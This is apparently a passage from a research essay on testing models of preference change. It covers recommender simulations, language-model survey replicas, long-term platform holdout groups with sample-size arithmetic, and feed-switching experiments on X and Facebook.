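Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wrong choice model, in which $\beta$ varied around the circle differently from how it did for the simulated users. The error in predicting choices rose, then fell when they assumed a less wrong choice model. This is the most useful finding for work with real data, because a platform can measure this error on its own logs. It could therefore try several choice models and discard those that predict choices badly.

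This partly supports Carroll and colleagues' view that checking predictions of behavior can give confidence about preferences. Poor choice predictions give the designer good reason to distrust the preference estimates. But good ones would justify trust only if every important error about preferences also made the choice predictions worse. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices. They found that this caused little trouble in their experiment, because restricting the model's beliefs to blends of a few bell-shaped curves was enough to recover good estimates. Nobody knows whether a similar restriction would suit real people.

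A case in which the warning fails is easy to construct. Suppose the app offers Ana one cooking video and one political video each evening. In January it always puts the cooking video on top, and she picks the political one on 10 percent of evenings. By December it always puts the political video on top, and she picks it on 80 percent.

One model leaves out position, so it fits the log with an enormous increase in Ana's taste for politics. Another model assumes that the top position multiplies the odds of a pick by six and that Ana's preferences have not changed. Under the second model, she would pick politics 40 percent of the time in both months if position had no effect, which is odds of 2 to 3. Putting cooking on top lowers those odds to 1 to 9, or 10 percent, and putting politics on top raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The two models have identical choice errors. If the second model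 is correct, a designer who uses the first will penalize the recommender for a preference shift that never happened.

The company could test the two models by shuffling the two videos on a few evenings in December. When cooking is on top, the first model predicts that Ana will still pick politics 80 percent of the time, and the second predicts 10 percent. The wrong model's choice error would rise, as it did in the 2022 simulation. So the warning depends on how much the menus vary. Carroll and colleagues' menus varied a great deal, since half of their histories came from a recommender that picked menu types at random. A commercial platform's menus probably vary much less, because its recommender is designed to show users what they are likely to click. Shuffling would not resolve the ambiguity, described in the first section, between stronger preferences and more consistent choices.

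### What the test world leaves out

Carroll and colleagues tested their method in a simulation they built, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the results would carry over to real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world and may take far more data, and more varied data, to predict. They chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning recommender could gain from manipulating users, which is not true of every real setting. Unlike Ana, who can close the app, their simulated users must also pick something from every menu.

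The simulation also leaves out outside events, which matters more for a model of natural preference change. Users' preferences respond only to their menus and their own current preferences, so the transformer never had to predict the effects of anything like Ana's new job or the election. Its success shows that menus and choices can be enough to recover how preferences change, provided that the choice formula is right, the menus are varied and no outside events affect preferences. Researchers have to compare simulated people with real people to find out whether they change in the same way.

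### Simulated listeners after four years

Many recommender simulations use artificial users who copy the past behavior of real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested how long such copies stay realistic. They used five years of listening records from 1,262 people who were 12 to 25 years old in October 2011. They trained a recommender on the first six months and used the next six to fit a choice model to each listener. In this model, a genre's appeal depends on how often and how recently the listener has heard it. They then simulated those second six months and the following four years, week by week. The recommender offered ten artists, the simulated listener picked some, and the recommender learned from the picks.

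They compared the genres of the artists that real and simulated listeners discovered over the same four weeks, using a score on which 1 means identical. For listeners who were 13 at the start, the score was 0.684 in the first month, 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. Alternative music made up 17.1 percent of the artists these teenagers discovered at first and 12.9 percent by age 17, but in the simulation it stayed between 21 and 24 percent. Only 42 listeners were 13 at the start, but agreement declined almost equally for listeners of every age.

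With one of the two recommendation algorithms, the simulated listeners drifted nearly as far from their early tastes as real listeners did, but in different directions. Their picks had an average similarity of 0.646 to their early tastes, compared with 0.632 for real listeners. The simulation would therefore have done well on a test that measured only the amount of change.

These figures also suggest that the simulation was no better than assuming no change. A forecast that repeated each listener's first six months would have scored 0.632 on average over the whole period. With the same algorithm, the simulation averaged 0.625 even during the six months to which Ungruh and colleagues had fitted it, and its score declined afterward. The comparison slightly favors the forecast because six months of real listening gives a smoother genre mix than four weeks of simulated picks. Still, anyone who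 proposes a preference-dynamics model should have to show that it beats this forecast.

The study is unusual because it directly tests predicted change over several years. It does not test natural preference change, because the listeners could use any recommender they liked, and nobody recorded what they would have played without one. The choice model was also simple, in that listeners could discover artists only through the recommender.

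### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers have also begun to use language models as replicas of particular people. Most of these studies measure how well a replica reproduces a person's answers at one time. In the best known example, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model the transcripts and survey answers, and asked it to answer other questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. The replicas matched 72.8 percent of answers, while always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. When asked again two weeks later, the participants matched 79.5 percent of their own earlier answers. This is a sensible benchmark because a replica can hardly be expected to agree with people more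 often than they agree with themselves. The replicas got about two thirds of the way from the 59.3 percent baseline to this benchmark. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent.

The replicas were less successful at predicting what people do. In economic games with real money, they were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. They also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. That error would be serious in a preference-dynamics model, whose purpose is to predict how people respond to what they encounter.

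Two weeks is too short for most preferences to change, so a replica can do well on such a test even if it cannot predict change. Testing against later answers does not necessarily solve this problem. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built replicas of members of a Dutch panel survey from information collected before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onward. The best replicas matched 54 percent of individual answers in the panel's core questionnaires, against 48 percent for a language model given no information about the respondent. The improvement was much larger for the predicted distribution of answers to each question, whose distance from the real distribution fell by over 40 percent. These results support the population claim more than the individual one. But the earlier and later answers were to different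 questions, so Jia and colleagues could not tell whether a replica's predictions reflected changes in anybody's views.

Replicas can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) surveyed simulated people twice and counted how often their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. With one language model, several standard methods produced such switches in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.1 percent for real people who answered ten days apart. The paper's own method reduced this to 7.4 percent. A designer who used one of the standard methods to forecast natural preference change would count this noise as predicted change.

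When real events do test people's opinions, replicas have responded wrongly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) re-created a 2017 South Korean exercise in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the arguments and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. In the simulation, six language models each played 498 people from the first survey. Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the models. Discussion then moved it by up to 18 points, and all six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors. A forecast of no change from discussion would have been more accurate than any of the six. The panels moved in much the same way when the simulated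 citizens could not see each other's arguments.

Each simulated citizen was based on only five facts about a real person, and the simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one. The organizers also released only totals for the later surveys, so many people could have switched in opposite directions while the figure stayed at 59 percent. Individual data from another experiment suggest a similar weakness, though. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people with extreme attitudes changed their minds less than people with mild ones, but their replicas showed the opposite pattern.

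*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing language models on long-term change in individuals. It used a survey of the same Americans, conducted six times between 1986 and 2019. The models predicted each person's 2019 answer from their earlier answers, including those to the same question. The best of 35 openly available models was right 65 percent of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. The estimate does not cover reasoning models or models with further training for the task, which may do better.

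Accuracy alone is hard to interpret here, because many people give the same answer every time. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question in two surveys and 200 of them change their answer. A program that copies everyone's earlier answer is right 80 percent of the time and misses every change. A model that correctly predicts 100 of the changes, but also predicts 100 that never happen, is also right 80 percent of the time. Only the second could help predict preference change, and researchers would have to report results separately for the people who changed to tell the two apart.

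## Randomized groups kept away from a system for years

Simulated people cannot show what real people would want without a system, so some real people have to live without it. Several platforms have kept randomly chosen users on a baseline for months or years, usually to measure the effect of advertising or the value of the platform's own improvements. No platform has published a test of a preference-dynamics model on such a holdout group, but the existing groups show how a company could run such a test and what would distort the result.

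### Building the group

Facebook has kept a group of users without ads in the main feed since 2013, and its procedure is a good one to copy. When someone opens an account, Facebook gives it an ID number and runs that number through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output determines whether the person sees the ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, report that people stay in their group for as long as they use Facebook, and that new accounts keep entering both groups.

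A company that wants to know what never-exposed users come to prefer has to assign people to groups on their first day. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with TipTop, a pseudonym for a TikTok-like platform in India. The platform switched 2 million users to a feed of random posts from February to December 2023. These users had already spent time with a personalized feed, so their later preferences are those of people who lost it.

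The comparison group also needs protection from other experiments. Platforms run many at once, and any of them could change what ordinary users see. TipTop therefore set aside another 6 million users, kept them on the normal feed, and excluded them from other experiments.

The company must then decide what to give holdout members instead of the system. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) later compared them with users who had the ranked feed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.6 million Netflix subscribers, some of whom kept an old version of the recommender while the rest received every update.

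| Platform | Who was held back | What they got | Length at the time of study | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 0.5% of users | The usual feed without ads | 9 years | Price to give up Facebook for a month |
| Twitter (Huszár and colleagues) | 1% of users | A chronological feed | 4 years | Reach of political posts |
| TipTop (Kalra) | 1% of users | Random posts | 11 months | Viewing and sharing of hateful posts |
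| Netflix (Aridor and colleagues) | Part of a sample of 8.6 million | The recommender as it stood at the start | 60 days | Which titles people watched |

These baselines measure different things. The Netflix group cannot show natural preference change, because its members had a recommender throughout. Facebook's group sees no ads, but Facebook's ranking algorithm still chooses the posts that fill the space. The random baselines also differ from each other. TipTop's engineers replaced each user's taste profile, the list of numbers the recommender uses to predict what that user will like, with a random one from near the average. Users therefore saw something like a random draw from the average user's feed. Carroll and colleagues' simulated random recommender showed an even mix of everything, so a forecast made for their baseline would need adjusting before anyone could test it on TipTop's.

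Platforms keep these groups small because withholding a successful system is expensive. On TipTop, the random feed cut the time people spent on the app by 35 percent in the first month. Platforms also avoid telling members which group they are in, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently or give the answers they think the researchers want. TipTop's users had agreed to experiments in general when they accepted the terms of service, but did not know about this one. A platform can conceal that it has removed an ad or reordered a feed, but not that it has withheld a chatbot.

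A holdout must also last as long as the forecast it tests. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues kept almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora in nine groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months. According to an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. A second Pandora experiment, in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied the number of ads for more than 7 million people over 18 months. The effect on listening took over a year to settle and the effect on paid subscriptions settled within six months, but preferences may take more or less time than either.

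### Registering the forecast

A designer could store a forecast for every new user and score it a year later against the holdout members' answers, as described in the section on theory. Other people have more reason to trust the result if the designer deposits a dated copy with an outside registry before the outcomes exist.

The deposit should include the exact question the company will ask in a year, the scoring rule, and the simple forecasts the model has to beat, such as "nobody changes". It should also say how the designer will handle people who have left by then.

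None of the four platforms did this, and they had no reason to. Facebook's experiment began in 2013 without a registered plan, although the researchers did register their 2022 survey. Another registration, Brynjolfsson's *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, dates from 2025, three years after the survey. Registering late does limited harm when the result is a simple difference between two groups, but it would make a forecast worthless, because the designer could have adjusted the model until it matched the answers.

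### Nine years without ads

In March and April 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed Facebook users in 13 countries to find out whether ads made Facebook less valuable to the people who saw them. Of the 53,083 people who gave usable answers, 39,647 had ads in their feed and 13,436 did not.

Asking people what Facebook is worth to them invites careless answers, so the survey offered them money to stop using it for a month. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. The researchers told people that some of those who accepted would actually be paid.

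This gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $40 to Ana. If she refuses $50, she may miss a good deal, and if she accepts $30, she may get a bad one. She cannot raise the offer by pretending to value Facebook more, because the amount does not depend on her answer. Each answer shows only whether one person's price is above or below one amount, but thousands of answers show what share of people refuse each amount. The median price is the amount that half would refuse. Of the 381 people who were emailed a real offer, 170 accepted it, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and collected the money.

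The median price was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18, about a tenth of the median price, so the effect of ads on value is probably smaller than that in either direction.

However, people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than people without them, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A company that measured liking by time spent would have concluded that ads made people like Facebook less.

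Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer several explanations. Ads may send people to other websites, which shortens their visits without making Facebook less valuable to them, or they may replace posts that would have held people's attention longer. Some ads may also be useful in themselves. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it only compares people who were shown ads with people who were shown none.

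The two results conflict less than they seem to. If stated value had fallen by the same 9.4 percent as viewing time, the median price would have dropped by about $3.00. That drop is slightly smaller than the survey could reliably detect, and it falls just inside the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. So the survey rules out a fall in value much steeper than the fall in viewing time, but not a proportional one. A designer who registers a forecast should name the one outcome that will decide the test. Otherwise a model could fail on viewing time, pass on stated value and still be declared a success.

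Neither outcome is a preference of the kind the model predicts. Two people may both want $32 to give up Facebook, one because of its cooking groups and the other because of its political ones. The published results also don't cover what the two groups thought of brands and products. This is a missed opportunity, because advertisers pay to change what people want, and asking both groups about brands and products would have been a nine-year test of how preferences develop without the ads.

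Members of the group can also still see a few ads in other parts of Facebook, and presumably plenty elsewhere. Many may also have seen ads in their feed before the experiment began in 2013. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that members have never had ads in their feed, but they also report that the median person in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, so most respondents must have joined before the experiment began. The finding of no difference in value did hold separately among the third of respondents who had joined most recently.

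### What Twitter's holdout measured

Twitter's group was closer to what a test of natural preference change needs. It included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and its members had never had a ranked feed. Because they had chosen whom to follow without a ranked feed of their own, much of the first section's objection to chronological feeds does not apply to them.

Huszár and colleagues used the holdout group to study which politicians the algorithm favored. They compared it with a group that had the ranked feed, made up of 4 percent of the remaining accounts. In each group, they measured the share of users who saw a party's posts, counting a post as seen if at least half of it was on a user's screen for half a second. They defined amplification as the percentage by which the share was higher in the ranked-feed group, so equal shares meant 0 percent and a doubled share meant 100 percent.

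Between April and August 2020, the ranked feed amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart in six of seven countries. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

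These results cover only what appeared on people's screens. A Canadian who scrolled past a Conservative post with irritation counts the same as one who read it and changed their vote. In a preference-dynamics model, the input is what each feed shows and the output is what people then come to want. Huszár and colleagues measured only the input. Twitter could have measured the output by asking both groups the same political questions. Four years after the split, the answers would have shown whether a ranked feed had changed its users' politics, but no such survey appears in the study.

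In telephone surveys after the TipTop experiment, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between random-feed users and other users, and the surveys were precise enough to rule out a difference as small as 5 percentage points. If that finding is right, a year of personalized recommendations made little difference to those attitudes in people who had already had a personalized feed. The finding does not show what their attitudes would have been if they had never had one.

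### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company measures preferences on a numerical scale and compares the averages of two groups of $n$ people each. The company expresses the difference in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is then $\sqrt{2/n}$.

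Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To pass 80 percent of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same multiplier to get $3.18.) For a difference of $d$ standard deviations, this means

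$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}.$$

If $d$ is 0.03, $n$ is about 17,400 people per group. Halving the difference would quadruple the number.

A difference of 0.03 standard deviations is small for one person but can matter on a large platform. If 60 percent of users prefer cooking, that difference is about 1.5 percentage points, or 15 million people on a platform with a billion users.

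Exposed users are plentiful, so the company can survey many more of them than holdout members. With a very large exposed group, about 8,700 holdout members would be enough. Facebook's survey had more than that and, ignoring the weighting, could have detected a difference of about 0.028 standard deviations in an ordinary survey average.

The holdout group must be much larger than the number of answers needed, because most people ignore surveys. In Facebook's no-ads group, 3.1 percent of the people who saw the invitation completed the survey. At that rate, 17,400 answers require about 560,000 holdout members who see the invitation. If the holdout group is 0.5 percent of users, the platform needs at least 112 million users. A platform with a million users and a 1 percent holdout would get about 310 answers, and could reliably detect only shifts of about 8 percentage points or more in the share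 who prefer cooking. When few people respond, those who do may also differ from those who don't, so researchers have to reweight the answers, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did.

The group claim, which concerns people with particular characteristics, requires even more answers. If people like Ana make up 5 percent of users, an ordinary survey would need 348,000 answers per group to include 17,400 from people like her. A survey at sign-up reduces the required number, because the researchers can compare people who gave similar answers at the start. If answers at sign-up have a correlation of 0.7 with answers a year later, the number falls by about half.

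Choosing between two forecasts takes far fewer people than measuring a small treatment effect, because both forecasts are scored on the same answers and much of the chance variation cancels out. In the example from the section on theory, a model that allowed for change had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.20 for a model that assumed none. About 130 holdout members would be enough to show with 80 percent power that the first is better. More people are needed when a model's errors are smaller. If the true probabilities of preferring cooking are 90 percent for one half of users and 30 percent for the other, and a model predicts 85 and 35 percent, detecting the error takes about 1,900 people. The platform with 310 answers could therefore reject a bad model, but it has too few answers to correct small errors in a good one.

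### When the system reaches the holdout group anyway

Suppose Ana's friend Carla is in the holdout group. Carla never gets a recommendation, but she watches the political videos Ana sends her and argues with Ana about politics over dinner, so part of the recommender's effect on Ana reaches Carla too.

This kind of spillover can make an accurate model look worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose that 30 percent of users would prefer politics after a year in which nobody had the recommender, and that 50 percent would after a year with it. Because of friends like Ana, 38 percent of the holdout group prefer politics. The experiment then shows an effect of 12 points instead of 20. A model that correctly forecast 30 percent appears to be off by 8 points, while a model that forecast 38 percent appears exactly right. A larger holdout group would make the estimate more precise without removing this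 bias.

Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that members of Twitter's holdout saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds. They expect that this made the groups more alike, so that their figures underestimate the algorithm's effect, but they did not try to correct for it. Holdout members also saw posts written for an audience with ranked feeds, which is the problem Stray and colleagues raised.

How much this matters depends on the platform. Kalra argues that spillovers were small on TipTop because its users rarely follow each other and mostly share posts through WhatsApp, a separate app. A video app like Ana's may resemble TipTop more than Twitter, except for the dinners.

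Whether a holdout group is a fair test also depends on which baseline the designer means. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their experiment measures what happens when one person stops seeing ads while everyone else continues. If everyone stopped, prices, products and the content on Facebook would change as well. A holdout group spread thinly across a platform is a fair test of forecasts about one person who goes without the system while others keep using it. Carla's dinners are then part of the baseline rather than a flaw. But if "natural" means a world without the system, no such group can provide the data.

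A partial remedy is to assign whole communities, such as schools or towns, so that most of a member's friends are in the same group. The cost is a loss of precision, because people in one community resemble each other and each additional person adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of people per community and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in preferences that lies between communities. If $\rho$ is 0.02 and communities have 200 people, each group needs about 87,000 people in 434 communities instead of 17,400 individuals. With towns of 10,000, it needs 3.5 million people in 350 towns. Adding people to each town hardly helps, because the number of towns is what counts. People also have friends in other towns, and a whole town without a popular feature is hard to conceal.

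Holdout members may also find a substitute for the system. The TipTop users whom the random feed affected most reported spending more time on other platforms, which Kalra suggests could simply move harmful behavior elsewhere. In practice, their baseline was random posts on TipTop plus more recommendations from other platforms. That could be one reason their political attitudes did not differ from other users'.

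The company cannot stop people in the group kept away from its system from using AI elsewhere, but it can measure how much they do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and monitored them more closely than most studies do. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81 percent complied fully. The researchers would still have missed anyone who used a rival assistant on a phone and didn't admit it.

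Such control is expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $40 a week. At that rate, keeping 17,400 people away from AI for a year would cost about $36 million, and people might want a higher weekly payment to stay away for a year than for two weeks. Paying and monitoring people also ends any concealment.

After measuring outside use, researchers can keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned and report how much exposure differed between the groups. Dropping the holdout members who used a rival system would undo the random assignment, because people who stay away from every AI system for a year probably differ from those who don't. If 90 percent of the exposed group and 40 percent of the holdout group used some recommender, and their average preferences differ by 6 points, then the effect on the people whose use the assignment changed is about $6/0.5$, or 12 points.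 This assumes that assignment affects preferences only through use. The result is an average effect for those people, not the distribution of natural preferences that the model was supposed to predict.

### Whether to withhold

The best argument for a holdout group is that nobody knows whether the system is good for people. A company that gives a new recommender to everybody is also experimenting on its users, but it has no comparison group that could reveal harm. A holdout exposes fewer people to the risks of the new system. Its members may get the better product, as Facebook users without ads arguably did.

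The main objection is about consent. People cannot agree to a particular experiment that only works if they don't know about it, and accepting a platform's terms of service is weak consent to years of different treatment. Outside review is also uneven. An ethics board at Brown University approved the survey part of Kalra's study, but no such board reviewed the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

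Running the test for longer makes the problem worse. If the exposed group shows signs of addiction six months into a year-long test, the company should stop giving them the system. If the system turns out to be valuable, the company should offer it to the holdout group. Either change ends the test early, and a test that the company can finish only by ignoring what it learns is hard to defend.

Companies could ask new users to enter a lottery between versions of the product, without telling them which version they got, and let them leave at any time. An independent board could review the results every few months and stop the test under rules written in advance. Some participants would leave, and the findings would apply only to people who agree to such lotteries. Such a test seems acceptable for a recommender, where holdout members get a chronological feed that many people choose anyway. It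 is much harder to accept for an AI assistant that people rely on for their work. Zhao and colleagues, whose participants became less lonely without AI, still consider complete abstention undesirable because people would lose AI's benefits.

### AI assistants

As of December 2026, no company or research group appears to have published a long-term holdout for an AI assistant. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest randomized trial of access that comes close. The trial followed 7,137 office workers for six months, half of whom got an AI tool inside the software they already used. It measured how they worked but didn't measure changes in what they wanted.

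In the closest thing to a preference test, Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) worked with OpenAI and asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, which suggests that the conversations caused at least part of the shift. But everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so we don't know how their preferences would have changed in that time without it.

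Other trials are about as short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares versions of a companion-like AI over a month, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) follows people's moral judgments for about two weeks. The evidence that covers a full year does not come from random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The heaviest users may have been changing in a different direction from other users from the start.

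A long holdout may become harder to run each year. Zhao and colleagues note that people who do not use AI are becoming scarce, and a person who signs up for an assistant and is refused will open another. A company could more easily withhold one feature. It might, for example, give a random 1 percent of new users an assistant that never remembers earlier conversations, and a year later ask them the same questions it asks everyone else. Such a group could test forecasts of how an assistant's memory affects what people want, but not forecasts of what they would want if they had never used an assistant.

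## Experiments that switch a system on, off or to another version

Outside researchers usually recruit people who already use a platform and randomly change what some of them see, because they cannot keep newcomers away from the platform's system for years the way Facebook and Twitter did. They can switch the system on for people who had it off, switch it off for people who had it on, or replace it with another version. These experiments last weeks or months, and what they can show about natural preference change depends on the direction of the switch.

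### X's algorithm, on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. That summer, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 76 percent had the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

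The study contains two experiments. In one, the researchers randomly assigned people who began on the chronological feed to stay there or switch the algorithm on. In the other, they randomly assigned people who began on the algorithmic feed to stay there or switch the algorithm off. The table compares those who switched with those who began on the same feed and stayed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
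|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
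| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 standard deviations | 0.00 standard deviations |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant except the one on partisanship and hostility. None of the effects of switching off were.

The policy priorities are closest to what a preference-dynamics model predicts, because participants ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by importance. Views on the Trump investigations also depend on beliefs about the facts. Partisanship did not change, so a model could correctly predict that a feed would not change party loyalty and still fail to predict its effect on people's priorities.

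A small sample does not explain why switching off had no detectable effect. About three times as many people began on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations for the attitude index. Undoing even half of the effect of switching on would have lowered the index by about 0.06, but the estimated change was slightly above zero.

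### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed users 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching it off did not detectably change which accounts people followed.

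The researchers then worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain, based on the accounts they now followed. For people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60 percent. The Knight Institute simulation described in the first section produced the same pattern with artificial users. When people on X switch back to the chronological feed, the algorithm probably still has some influence on what they see, through the accounts they followed while using it.

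That last step is an inference, because Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. They showed that switching it on changes whom people follow, and that switching it off does not detectably do so. It is reasonable to conclude that people would keep following the accounts they gained from the algorithm after switching back, but nobody has observed this.

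The asymmetry means that withdrawal experiments may fail to distinguish between models of preference change. Suppose that in one model X's algorithm never influences anyone's politics, and in another it permanently shifts people's priorities during their first months on the site. Both models predict that experienced users who switch the algorithm off will have the same priorities as those who keep it on. A null result therefore fits both, even though they make very different predictions about what users would have wanted without the algorithm.

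People taken off a system differ from how they would have been if they had never used it (see the section on theory). A safeguard that treated their priorities as natural would protect any lasting influence of the original system and penalize another system for undoing it.

The results still support a forecast that people who stop using the algorithm now will change little politically in their first seven weeks on the chronological feed.

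### Two groups that chose their feeds

The asymmetry has a rival explanation. Random assignment determined who switched feeds, but not which feed they began on. People who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than those on the algorithmic feed, used X more often and were more likely to have a college education (63 percent against 56). Perhaps the algorithm influences people like them and has never had much effect on the rest.

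Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that people whose characteristics made them likely to choose the chronological feed did not respond differently from other people. But they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could matter. For example, someone with a strong desire for control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one.

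Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of the people who began on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the study cannot show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. She adds that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a longer period.

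A better experiment would adapt the design in the theory section that randomizes people twice. It would randomly assign a single pool of chronological-feed users to stay on that feed for 14 weeks, use the algorithmic feed for 14 weeks, or use the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then switch back. Differences between people who choose different feeds could no longer explain the result.

Such an experiment would need many more people. If half of the 0.12 effect persisted after the switch back, detecting it would take about 4,400 people per group by the formula in the previous section, although surveying people beforehand would reduce that number. Only 1,206 people in the whole X study began on the chronological feed, but the platform itself could easily find enough people.

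### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

The X results also changed how researchers can interpret an earlier experiment. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

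Their political attitudes did not detectably change over three months. Guess concluded that there was "limited evidence" of effects on political attitudes or on behavior off the platforms (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, which also had no detectable effect on their opinions.

Both experiments withdrew Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm from people who had already used it, often presumably for years, and who kept their friends and followed accounts. The results are good evidence that changing the feed for three months does little to the politics of experienced users, but they do not rule out that the algorithms had influenced those users earlier. The X results do not show that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had such an influence, since X in 2023 had a different owner, different content and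 different users.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest comparing the effects of quitting a platform with those of changing its feed. If followed accounts preserve an algorithm's influence, quitting should have larger effects because it also removes those accounts. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. In 2020, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the preregistered threshold for significance. These results support their explanation only weakly, because people who quit Facebook also lose posts from their friends, news and everything else on the site.

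### Five other ways to rank a feed

The largest recent experiment replaced the ranking on social media platforms instead of switching it off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group of 2,729 kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election.

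Two of the alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third added posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value, and a fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

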